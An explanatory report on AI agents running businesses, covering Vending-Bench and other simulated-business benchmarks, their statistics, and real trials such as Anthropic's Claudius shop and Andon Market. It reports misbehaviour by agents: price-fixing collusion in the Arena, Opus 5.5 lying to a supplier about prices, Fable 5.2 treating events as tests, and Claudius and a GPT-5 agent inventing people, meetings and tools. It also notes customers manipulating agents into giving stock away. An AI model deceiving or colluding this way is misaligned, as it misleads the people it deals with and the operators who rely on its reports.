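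A final balance is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reports an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year. That is about $170 a day, or what nearly 17 products as profitable as the invented drink would earn. Epoch AI concludes that even the top models achieve a small fraction of skilled human performance. But Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 from a strategy rather than measuring it from a person who played for a year. The $844 from the first version can't serve as the comparison instead, because that version differs in length and scoring.

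### Several agents in one place

In the ordinary version of Vending-Bench, an agent has no competitors at its location. In Vending-Bench Arena, agents at the same location compete for customers. They may trade or cooperate, but each agent's score is its own balance.

Trade between agents can help both sides. Suppose one agent buys 500 cans at 80 cents each, while its neighbour orders 50 at a time and pays $1 each. If the first agent sells some of its cans to the neighbour for 90 cents each, both gain 10 cents a can. But the neighbour then has cheaper stock to compete for the same customers, so the first agent has to judge whether the sale is worth it.

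The agents communicate by email, which agents in several rounds have used to fix prices. In a summer 2026 round between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, they wrote under human pseudonyms and could also contact a simulated management office. According to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, the office never intervened, even when rivals complained about Opus.

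Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 on the leaderboard is from running the machine alone for a year, but Dagens and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both reported it as though the model had earned the money against its rivals in that round.

The difference matters because competition lowers the scores. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives both results for the same three models. Each ran six times alone, and all three then met in four Arena games:

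| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and was well ahead in both settings. Grok finished $1,302 ahead of Opus when they ran alone but $164 behind it in the Arena. With such a small gap and only four games, that reversal could easily be chance. It might also mean that Opus copes better with rivals, since its balance was only 12% lower in the Arena than alone, while the other two agents' balances were about a quarter lower. Arena scores also depend on who else is playing, so the same agent could earn more against weaker competitors.

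### The leading scores since November 2025

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first reported leader on Vending-Bench 2, with $5,478, according to Sherwood News' *gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning*. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 overtook it with just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 then raised the record, and GPT-6 Astra passed them by a wide margin in September. The last column below shows each model's gain over the starting $500, spread evenly across the year.

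| Model | When it led | Average final balance | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 | $14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | $21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | between February and July 2026 | $10,937 | $29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | $29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 | $41 |

Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5 is large enough to take seriously, since Andon Labs gives margins of error of $1,074 for Astra and $2,094 for Opus 5. Astra's $1,087 lead over GPT-6 Sol is only about the size of its own margin of error.

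Sol also costs less to run, at $104 in fees to the model's provider per simulated year, compared with $810 for Astra. If the simulated dollars were real and the business had to pay those fees, Astra's advantage would shrink to $381.

These are arithmetic means, which a few very good runs can raise. The leaderboard can also display geometric means, which penalise inconsistency more heavily. Suppose one agent finishes four runs with $10,000 and a fifth with $500, while another finishes all five with $7,000. The first agent has the higher arithmetic mean, $8,100 against $7,000. But its geometric mean, the fifth root of the five balances multiplied together, is about $5,500, while the second agent's is still $7,000. An owner with a single machine might reasonably prefer the second agent because its results are more consistent.

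Newer models have not always done better. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 earned nearly $2,000 less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged only $5,422. xAI's Grok models improved with each version tested. Grok 4.3 lost almost all of its starting money, ending with an average of $35. Grok 4.5 made $3,887 and Grok 4.6 made $9,047.

The record rose by about $1,000 a month between Gemini 3 Pro and Astra. A line that Andon Labs fitted through the leading scores rises by $822 a month. At either rate, a model would reach $63,000 in another four or five years, but there is no strong reason to expect progress to follow a straight line. An agent could improve suddenly if it found a much better supplier or product range, and one that already bought everything cheaply would have less left to gain.

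Astra's $15,515 is still the highest known score, but current models may be able to beat it. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon have no known Vending-Bench 2 results, though Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* lists them among the models given a robotics test in late November 2026. Andon Labs still listed Vending-Bench 2 in early December, alongside *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer benchmark in which agents run real businesses.

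The latest reported result is Claude Fable 5.2's 12th place, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 covered in mid-November in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). If no other models had joined the leaderboard since the September tests, that rank would put the model's balance between GPT-5.5's $7,524 and Opus 4.6's $8,018.

### What the better shopkeepers did

In the first version of Vending-Bench, the most useful skill was recovering from a mistake. An agent that checked its storage again after a failed delivery could do well with ordinary prices, because many of its competitors had stopped trading. On Vending-Bench 2, success depends more on what an agent pays for its goods.

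Gemini 3 Pro took its early lead largely by bargaining. In a comment quoted by Sherwood News, Andon Labs said that the model knew what to expect from a wholesaler and kept negotiating or looking elsewhere until it got a reasonable offer. It needed both abilities, because an agent that haggles hard but can't judge what cola should cost may accept a discount on an outrageous price.

GPT-5.1 was too trusting. In one case, it paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, and the company turned out to have gone out of business. Futurism also reports that the model bought cans of soda for $2.40 and energy drinks for $6. If the drink in the invented example had cost the agent $2.40, no selling price would have covered the machine's daily fee.

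An agent can get low purchase prices by lying. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. The savings add as much to the bank balance as they would if the agent had found a cheaper wholesaler.

Fable 5.2 had a different weakness. It paid too much for stock because it bargained poorly and its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices. According to 新智元, it recognised that it was in a simulation and recalled from the original paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It also suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was a test question. Knowing the sales formula would have helped it set selling prices, but not reduce what it paid suppliers.

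## What a simulated profit score shows about real ability

By mid-November 2026, GPT-6 Astra no longer held the Vending-Bench 2 record. 新智元 reported a balance of $15,515 for Astra and $16,484 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth with $9,628. Twelfth place would have implied a lower balance in September, before stronger models joined the leaderboard.

The $970 gap between Carbon and Astra may not mean that one would run a real shop better than the other. It could come from luck, tricks that work only on simulated suppliers, the settings each model ran with, or a model treating the scenario as probably fake.

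### How many runs it takes to separate two agents

Suppose agent A would average $1,000 more than agent B if both could run the simulation endlessly. Each agent's runs have a standard deviation of $2,000, so about two-thirds of them finish within $2,000 of its average. An evaluator runs each agent n times and compares the two averages. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which luck shifts the measured gap, is

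2000 × √(2/n).

With five runs each, that comes to $1,265, which is more than the gap between A and B. B would finish ahead of A in about one comparison out of five.

Researchers usually accept a gap as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors wide, because two equally good agents would produce one that wide only 5% of the time. For A to have an 80% chance of passing that test, its true lead has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

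1000 = 2.80 × 2000 × √(2/n)

n = 2 × (2.80 × 2000 / 1000)² ≈ 63

So the evaluator needs about 63 runs of each agent, whereas Andon Labs usually makes five or six. With five, the evaluator would detect A's lead only about one time in eight, but would have the same 80% chance of detecting a larger true gap of about $3,500.

Few evaluators could afford 63 runs of each model. A run of Vending-Bench 2 takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 75 for a typical coding benchmark, according to Andon Labs' slides, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026). A run costs $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, so comparing the two properly would cost about $58,000.

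The calculation also assumes that results cluster evenly around an average. In the first Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson found that every model collapsed in some runs, and a few collapses can affect the results more than ordinary variation does. An agent that collapses in one run out of five still has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of completing five runs without collapsing, which would leave its owner with no warning of the problem.

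Picking the top score from a long list adds a further bias. If ten equally good agents each had five runs with the same $2,000 spread, the luckiest would score about $1,400 above its true average. The leaderboard had more than sixty models in September, and although they were not equally good, the top score probably reflects some luck as well as skill.

Andon Labs prints a plus-or-minus figure beside each average, such as $1,074 for Astra and $2,094 for Claude Opus 5, but the leaderboard doesn't say what these figures measure. If they are the standard deviations of single runs, Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5 is about 4.1 standard errors, which is convincing. The lead is only about 1.8 standard errors if the figures are themselves standard errors, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In that case, single runs of Opus 5 would have a standard deviation of nearly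 $4,700, and detecting a $1,000 difference between two agents whose results vary that much would take about 340 runs of each.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) checked how stable its ranking was. It had 15 models each run a simulated export business ten times, starting with $80,000. The models' average final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488. Rankings from separate sets of five runs had a correlation of about 0.9, and the same group of models led in 98.7% of cases. Five runs can therefore separate a good agent from a poor one when the differences are this large, but they can't rank agents that perform similarly. All ten runs took place under the same market conditions, so the result doesn't show that the ranking would hold in a different market.

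*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) varied the market by using three seeds, numbers that fix a simulation's random events so that different agents can face the same economy. Each agent ran one of eight competing companies for 500 simulated days and had 24 results in total. When the researchers repeated one economy twice more, the average of the three runs gave the same overall ranking, but some agents swapped places in individual runs. Qwen 3.8 Max, which had made a small average profit, made an average loss in some of the repeats. The 24 results are also weaker evidence than 24 independent ones, because they come from only three economies.

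### Suppliers and customers made of software

Averaging more runs makes a score more precise without making the simulation more realistic. In Vending-Bench 2, a language model plays the suppliers and a formula determines the sales. These suppliers have no real expenses and may agree to prices that would put a real wholesaler out of business. For the invented drink in the previous section, a 25-cent discount was worth about $840 a year, nearly the gap between Carbon and Astra. An agent could gain that much by finding a phrase that happens to work on the model playing the supplier.

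In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) criticise the Vending-Bench series on these grounds, arguing that its suppliers respond unpredictably and can be manipulated. In their simulation, an agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops for a year, choosing from 6,886 products and 576 suppliers based on data from the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall. A fixed program sets the price each supplier will accept and how much it will concede. A language model only puts these decisions into words, so clever phrasing can't push the price below what the program allows.

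Customers follow fixed rules too. But a language model can make different choices each time it faces the same situation. Four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some of their five runs but not in others. The researchers therefore go too far when they conclude that differences in outcome come entirely from the agents and not from chance.

Fixed rules make a simulation easier to repeat, but no more like a real market. Real wholesalers can be charmed, offended or persuaded that a small customer will grow, and an agent that is good at this gets less credit in E-Commerce Bench. An agent might also learn the program's pattern of concessions, which would be useless elsewhere. MerchantBench, another year-long simulation of an online seller, avoids the problem by leaving out haggling. Fan and colleagues describe it as using real product data, with suppliers who appear as random events and are never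 dishonest. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of an agent's ability to get a good price, the skill that mattered most on Vending-Bench 2.

Pan and colleagues tested whether shortcuts could produce a high profit in their simulation. It uses supplier offers from the trading site Alibaba.com, and 60 scripted sellers compete with the agent. They wrote simple programs that differed only in whether they ran one part of the business sensibly, neglected it or tried to cheat it. Programs that set prices to cover all costs earned $50,300 more than those that used extreme mark-ups, and programs that chose products based on evidence of demand earned $63,600 more than those that bought the cheapest ones. The sensible programs did better in all five of the areas the paper highlights. This is good evidence that the shortcuts they tested don't work, but a capable agent may find others.

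The experiment also shows how much the designers' choices determine what the score rewards. Answering customers' questions carefully was worth only about $5,700 more than ignoring them. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84% of enquiries into sales, the highest rate of any model, yet its business did poorly overall. In a real shop, ignored customers might stay away for years or warn their friends. Business Arena lasts 30 simulated days, which stand for a year, so a bad reputation has little time to hurt sales.

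Breaking the law is far more expensive. An agent that sells without a required permit is fined at least $500 for the first offence, and the fine rises by $500 each time until it reaches $2,500 for the fifth and every later offence. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 offences, which cost it $51,750. With a flat fine of $500, the same offences would have cost about $11,350, and the model would have finished with about $40,000 more. It isn't clear which schedule is more realistic, since a regulator might miss most of the illegal sales or might close the business after the second one.

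### Reasoning settings, token charges and time limits

The same model can earn different amounts under different settings. Claude Opus 4.8 earned less on Vending-Bench 2 at its highest reasoning setting, where it thinks longest before acting, than at a lower one. If the score measured only how well a model could run a shop, thinking longer should not have lowered it.

One possible reason is that the agent may have to pay for its own output. At the reported charge of $100 per million tokens, the 60 to 100 million tokens Andon Labs gives for an average run would cost $6,000 to $10,000 a year, or $16 to $27 a day. An extra ten million tokens of reasoning would have to bring in another $1,000 to break even. The agent might also have overthought simple decisions or filled its limited memory faster. And if each setting had only a few runs, a modest difference could be due to chance.

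A developer could reasonably want to know which agent makes the most money after computing costs, but that doesn't show which agent makes the best decisions. A low score could mean that an agent runs its shop badly, or that it runs the shop well but generates so much text that computing costs reduce its profit.

Limits on time and memory cause similar problems. In CEO Arena, an agent plans a week at a time and has 60 minutes, 32 replies and about 131,000 tokens to make its decisions. If it doesn't submit its plan within those limits, the simulation discards the draft and keeps the old plan. A slow model could therefore lose money even if it had worked out the right price. E-Commerce Bench lets an agent keep only 20 notes and removes old messages from its memory when they reach 120,000 tokens. Over a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.7 lost messages totalling about four times that limit, while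 GPT-5.5 used far more tokens and lost 28 times the limit.

Giving every model its strongest setting doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Pan and colleagues ran all 15 models at maximum effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol also used a "pro" mode. This is a sensible way to find the best result each company's product can achieve, but it makes it harder to tell whether Sol is better at business or just had more computing power.

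The length of the test also affects how models rank. In a chart from Andon Labs' conference slides, Claude Fable 5 on its "High" setting was ahead of GPT-5.5 for much of the year, but GPT-5.5 overtook it near the end. If the test had been a few months shorter, Fable 5 would have ranked higher.

### Fable 5.2's suspicions

Fable 5.2 knew it was in a simulation and remembered reading about how the simulation worked. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), models whose training rewards bad behaviour find ways to justify it to themselves. Believing that nobody in the simulation is real could be one such justification, but that belief can also distort the score of a model that behaves well.

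A model that recognizes the simulation could score higher by using what it remembers, or by taking risks that it would avoid with someone's real savings. It may score lower if it is so suspicious of traps that it turns down good deals.

Fable 5.2 seems to have been too cautious. 新智元, relaying a post by Andon Labs, reports that it overpaid by 40% for the same goods and had trouble keeping track of what it had learned. For the invented drink, paying $1.40 a can instead of $1 would cut the highest possible profit by 31%, from $10.21 a day to $7.01. Fable's actual gain over its starting $500 was 43% smaller than Carbon's, so the overpayment could explain a large part of the shortfall.

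It isn't clear how much of Fable's overpaying came from suspicion. An agent that thinks a supplier may be fake has a reason to place small orders, and Fable's small orders kept it from getting wholesale prices. But a model can also negotiate badly for reasons unrelated to tests. Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to Fable's reluctance to take risks.

Many of the suspicions were correct, because Andon Labs does build supplier failures and refund demands into the simulation. But knowing this shouldn't have changed much, because the right response is usually the same whether or not an event is a test. For example, if a supplier closes, the shop needs another one.

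An evaluator could measure how recognizing the simulation affects a model's score by running the same model in two versions. One would keep the familiar vending machine and formula, and the other would use a different business, different names and a new rule for sales. A model that relied on descriptions of the simulation in its training data would lose its advantage in the second version. Since the businesses might also differ in difficulty, the evaluator would need to include models whose training data described neither.

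The problem may get worse when a simulation's code is public. Fan and colleagues have released the code for E-Commerce Bench, which lets other researchers check their work but could also let a future model learn the exact rules in training, not just the outline that Fable 5.2 recalled. Keeping the code secret would reduce that risk but make it harder for outsiders to spot mistakes in the simulation.

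### Do the rankings agree?

A skill that carries over to real businesses should at least carry over from one simulation to another. *EcoGym* (2026), by the AI agent team at the phone maker OPPO, tests this by giving the same models three simulated jobs: running a vending machine, earning money as a freelancer while avoiding burnout, and attracting daily users to an online content platform.

Among the nine models in EcoGym's main results, Gemini 3 Pro came first in vending and freelancing and second on the content platform. The order of the other models changed a great deal between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had the most users on the content platform but earned the least as a freelancer. Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, with 1 meaning the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order. The correlation is 0.20 between vending and freelancing, 0.40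 between vending and the content platform, and −0.32 between freelancing and the content platform. With nine models, a correlation would need to reach about 0.7 to be clearly different from zero.

Some of that disagreement is probably noise, since EcoGym's models had only three to five runs at each job and several scores were close. The jobs also differ more than two kinds of shop would. Freelancing, for example, involves solving programming and finance problems that never come up in running a vending machine.

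The larger business simulations have more in common, but their results are on very different scales:

| Simulation | Business | Results per model | Best average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Arena | Export business with $80,000, for 30 days that stand for a year | 10 | $188,488 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| CEO Arena | One of eight rival companies with $500,000 in cash, for 500 days | 24 | $116,940 gain (GPT-6 Astra) |
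| E-Commerce Bench | Up to four online shops with ¥100,000, for 365 days | 5 | ¥1,431,425 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| EcoGym's vending task | One vending machine, for 365 days | 5 | $11,272 (Gemini 3 Pro) |

A model's profit in one simulation doesn't predict what it would earn elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money by 14 in E-Commerce Bench but gained only about 19% in CEO Arena. It was one of the best models in both, so the difference mostly reflects how easy it was to make money in each market. Gemini 3 Pro made $11,272 from a simulated vending machine in EcoGym, about twice the $5,478 it made from one in Vending-Bench 2, where it had to bargain with suppliers.

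Models' rankings are more consistent across simulations than the amounts they earn. Sol was first in E-Commerce Bench, second in CEO Arena and fourth on Vending-Bench 2 in September, and it was among the leaders in Business Arena. Astra came first in CEO Arena and also led Vending-Bench 2 in September. DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly in both CEO Arena and Business Arena. This suggests that the strongest and weakest models differ in something more general than their fit to one simulation.

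Rankings in the middle are less consistent across benchmarks. Qwen 3.8 Max came third in CEO Arena and did best in E-Commerce Bench among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. But it was only ninth of 15 in Business Arena's table of model profiles, which lists the best earner first and the worst last. The team that develops Qwen also made E-Commerce Bench, so an independent check would be useful, although the benchmark puts Sol so far ahead that the team probably wasn't just trying to flatter its own model.

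A model with a good overall score can also have a serious weakness. Sol, for example, came 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud in E-Commerce Bench. Fan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but made only a middling profit. On Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, buying cheaply was one of the main things the leaders had in common. An owner who expects dishonest suppliers might therefore prefer Opus 4.7 to the model that earned the most.

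The disagreement grows when the work is not running a business. Astra earned about $5,900 more than Fable 5.2 on Vending-Bench 2, but Fable scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, and Astra scored 20.8%. The Remote Labor Index scores are Anthropic's figures, as repeated in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Drops New Fable At 20% Discount* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in promoting its own model, but even a much smaller lead for Fable would show that vending profits are a poor guide to other paid work.

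### Fixed strategies against language models

A model's profit is easier to judge when compared with what an ordinary computer program could earn in the same market. In CEO Arena, Yan and colleagues entered a program called Rule CEO that follows a fixed policy for prices, stock and spending. It came fourth of nine, with an average loss of $47,300. Three language models, Astra, Sol and Qwen, did better, but the other five lost between $114,500 and $434,880.

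In Business Arena, the best program finished with $436,195, more than twice the best language model's average. It kept estimates of demand and profit for each market, updated them as sales came in, and used them to set prices, advertising and new orders. Several simpler strategies modelled on real sellers also beat most of the language models.

These programs had an advantage over the language models. The researchers chose Rule CEO after a search across 75 simulated markets, whereas the models had no such practice. The Business Arena program used only information that the agents could see, but it was written with knowledge of how the market worked. The programs' profits, like Andon Labs' $63,000 estimate for Vending-Bench 2, show how much money is available in a simulation, not what a person new to it would make.

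Even so, some of the models' mistakes are hard to blame on unfamiliar rules. Qwen 3.7 Max used only 22% of its starting capital in Business Arena. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 charged the same price in every country even though it had noticed that delivery costs differed, and it lost money on 98 of 142 orders. Pan and colleagues can trace each gain or loss to the decisions that caused it, so they can distinguish errors like these from bad luck. They can also save the state of the business at a given moment and have another model take over from there. This makes agents much easier to compare, because they face the same crisis with the same stock, whereas in separate runs one agent's earlier choices might have left it nearly bankrupt.

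CEO Arena also uses its program, Rule CEO, to see where an agent's profit comes from. It replaces the agent with Rule CEO, keeps the same economy and seven rivals, and compares the results. Sol earned $131,550 more than the program on average, but its rivals together earned $221,220 less than they had against the program. Astra earned $116,360 more than the program, and its rivals together earned $350,330 more. By this measure, Sol added more to its own company's profit, but the market as a whole did much better with Astra.

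Those averages are uncertain because they come from only three economies, and Sol's effect on the market's total profit was positive in one of them. Rivals' losses also aren't necessarily bad for society, since customers may benefit when a company wins sales by offering a better price. The simulation doesn't measure that benefit. The results are still useful to an owner, because an agent that earns money mainly by winning customers from weak rivals may do much less well in a town with strong rivals or none.

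Yan and colleagues say they have not tested whether their results carry over to real companies. The most direct check would be to have the same agents run both simulated and real shops and compare the two rankings. Even with ten agents, the rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.65 to make chance an unlikely explanation. Each agent would also need to run enough real shops to average out differences in location and luck.

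## AI agents running businesses with real money and customers

Agents have run too few real businesses, and these differ too much, to compare reliably. Andon Labs set up most of them, some with Anthropic, and most have lost money. A loss can come from an agent's bad decisions, but also from high rent, customers trying to cause trouble, or a model that costs more to run than the business takes in.

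### Claude Sonnet 3.7's month in the office shop

In Anthropic's office shop, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent that staff called Claudius controlled everything from the stock to the prices. It took requests over Slack, the office chat system, and kept notes on its balance and expected cash flow. Anthropic's published copy of the agent's instructions leaves the starting balance blank but includes a warning not to order much more than the machine and storeroom could hold.

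Claudius could not send real email. Its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The trial therefore tested how Claudius dealt with real customers but not with real wholesalers.

The agent was good at finding products. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. After an employee suggested taking pre-orders, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. It also refused to supply sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances.

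Its pricing was much worse. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, passing up a profit of about $85. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, so it sold them at a loss.

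Claudius also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. If Claudius bought an item for $8 and normally sold it for $10, the discount would turn a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Besides misjudging prices, Claudius made things up. For a time, it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that didn't exist. On 31 March, it described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking company. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon The Simpsons.

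The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after noticing that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting, also invented, at which security staff had told it that the episode was a joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. It probably cost the shop very little, so an owner who looked only at the profit would hardly have noticed it.

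The shop's loss is a poor guide to how Sonnet 3.7 would have done with ordinary customers and independent suppliers. The individual mistakes are better evidence, because some were clear even from one short trial, such as passing up $100 for a $15 product. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but it still thought AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon" because better tools and models could fix most of the failures. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion because it sells the models, though it did go on to test it.

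### Newer models, stricter procedures and a chief executive

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and then on Sonnet 4.5. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. Claudius got customer relationship management software to track customers, orders and deliveries, and an inventory system that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. It could also compare suppliers in a web browser and collect a customer's money before placing an order. It still could not pay suppliers, so a person had to check each purchase.

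Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic credits procedures for much of this. In the first phase, Claudius often answered a request with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its new instructions required it to research both before replying. Customers then faced higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic's explanation is plausible because the procedure corrects a mistake it had already observed, and an agent that looks up the cost of a metal cube is less likely to sell it at a loss.

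Anthropic is much less sure that the new chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash, helped. Cash set Claudius targets such as selling 100 items in a week. After Cash started, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

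Replacing discounts with refunds can leave a shop worse off. Suppose a shop gives 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $10, costing $300 in total. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, it gives 20 discounts and 30 refunds, costing $340. Anyone who tracked only the discounts would think the chief executive had saved $160, when total costs had risen by $40.

Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Cash also sometimes made arithmetic mistakes when tracking its own targets. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a goal of $15,000 and said it had $12,287.25 still to earn, when the correct figure was $12,350.80. Anthropic suggests the business may have started making money in spite of Cash.

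A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. Anthropic considers it a more successful addition, partly because it let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, although this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave them itself. If the shop's accounts leave out the machine's price, they overstate the cubes' profit.

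It is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up, so there was no clear boundary between the two phases. Its staff had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have improved margins even without the other changes. And Anthropic's chart combines profits from all the locations, so the total could rise with the number of machines even if none was better run than the first. Anthropic could have learned more by introducing the new procedures in one city a month before the others.

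The second phase is good evidence that the newer models, tools and human checks together worked better than the original setup, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

People also protected the business's finances by stepping in before mistakes became expensive. Claudius and Cash were ready to sell an employee a contract for January onions at a price fixed in advance, until someone told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to hire anyone. Without supervision, mistakes like these could have cost the business far more than a few bad discounts.

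### Customers who try to trick the agent

After Anthropic's staff lost interest in fooling Claudius, the company handed control of it to Wall Street Journal reporters, who tried the set-ups from both phases. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt.

That result is strong evidence that the agent could not resist determined manipulation, but weak evidence about how it would treat ordinary customers. How much the weakness matters depends on what share of customers exploit it. Suppose an honest customer brings in $1 of profit and a manipulative one costs the shop $20. The shop breaks even when one customer in 21 is manipulative. The share is much higher in a newsroom testing a machine, and probably lower in an ordinary corner shop unless somebody posts a working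 trick online.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The agents, which used six models, served more than 500 people and made over $14,000 in sales, but none made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff intervened regularly. At each location, people tried to trick the agents several times on most days.

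One Claude Sonnet 4 agent held a "happy hour" in which it offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer then asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. After $13 of other orders, he had $48,987 of credit left, apparently without having paid anything. When the agent later asked Andon Labs for advice, it described the $1,000 as a "major cash injection".

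During the same happy hour, the agent offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It later estimated that the goods it had promised would cost $493,345, against $40 of revenue. Andon Labs counts the credit deal as a direct loss of $49,000, but credit costs a shop money only when customers spend it, and the agent later cancelled the happy-hour orders. The agent showed terrible judgement whatever the actual loss. This is also a reason to calculate an agent's profit from bank records rather than from its own description of its finances.

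People stopped other mistakes before they got that far. One agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing language algorithms for a customer who claimed to have a $1 million budget, but a human reviewer stopped it. Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal often helped them resist bad requests, and well-meaning customers sometimes reminded them. An owner could use that advice, but because people intervened, the results don't measure what the agent would have earned by itself.

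The agents also made things up to please people. A GPT-5 agent claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and when someone from Andon Labs questioned the claim, the agent invented a name and a list of inputs for the tool. Such answers may keep a customer happy briefly, and they do no harm until someone relies on them.

### Andon Market

Luna, the agent with $100,000 and a three-year lease in San Francisco, runs on Anthropic's Claude models and serves the public in a shop called Andon Market. The shop opened on 1 April 2026, and its rent is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

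Luna chose the stock, advertised for staff and conducted about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off. The workers report to Luna, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Andon Labs also has software that checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. These arrangements, described in News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), protect the workers from some of the experiment's risks.

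According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a little over $60,000 of Luna's $100,000 remained after about five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and running the AI had cost about as much. World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元* also reports a loss of $40,000, but after four months. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says Luna was "down $62,000" at about the same time, but that figure may be the money left rather than the money lost.

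These figures can't include every cost. If Luna started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and had $60,000 left, it spent about $60,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500 and the AI bill to $20,000, which leaves only $2,500 for stock, wages, furniture and everything else. Andon Labs is therefore almost certainly paying at least one of the large bills from another account.

A fuller set of accounts would probably look worse. Suppose the goods cost half of what they sold for, and one employee worked 40 hours a week for 22 weeks at $20 an hour. The result would be

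$20,000 − $10,000 − $37,500 − $20,000 − $17,600 = −$65,100.

The true loss could be larger or smaller, since the wage and the cost of goods are guesses. Comparing cash balances also leaves out the value of any unsold books and candles.

Even a very good shopkeeper might have lost money there. If goods cost half their selling price, the shop needs $15,000 of sales a month just to cover the rent, but its sales averaged about $4,000. Andon Labs took on the lease, so Luna is not responsible for that part of the problem.

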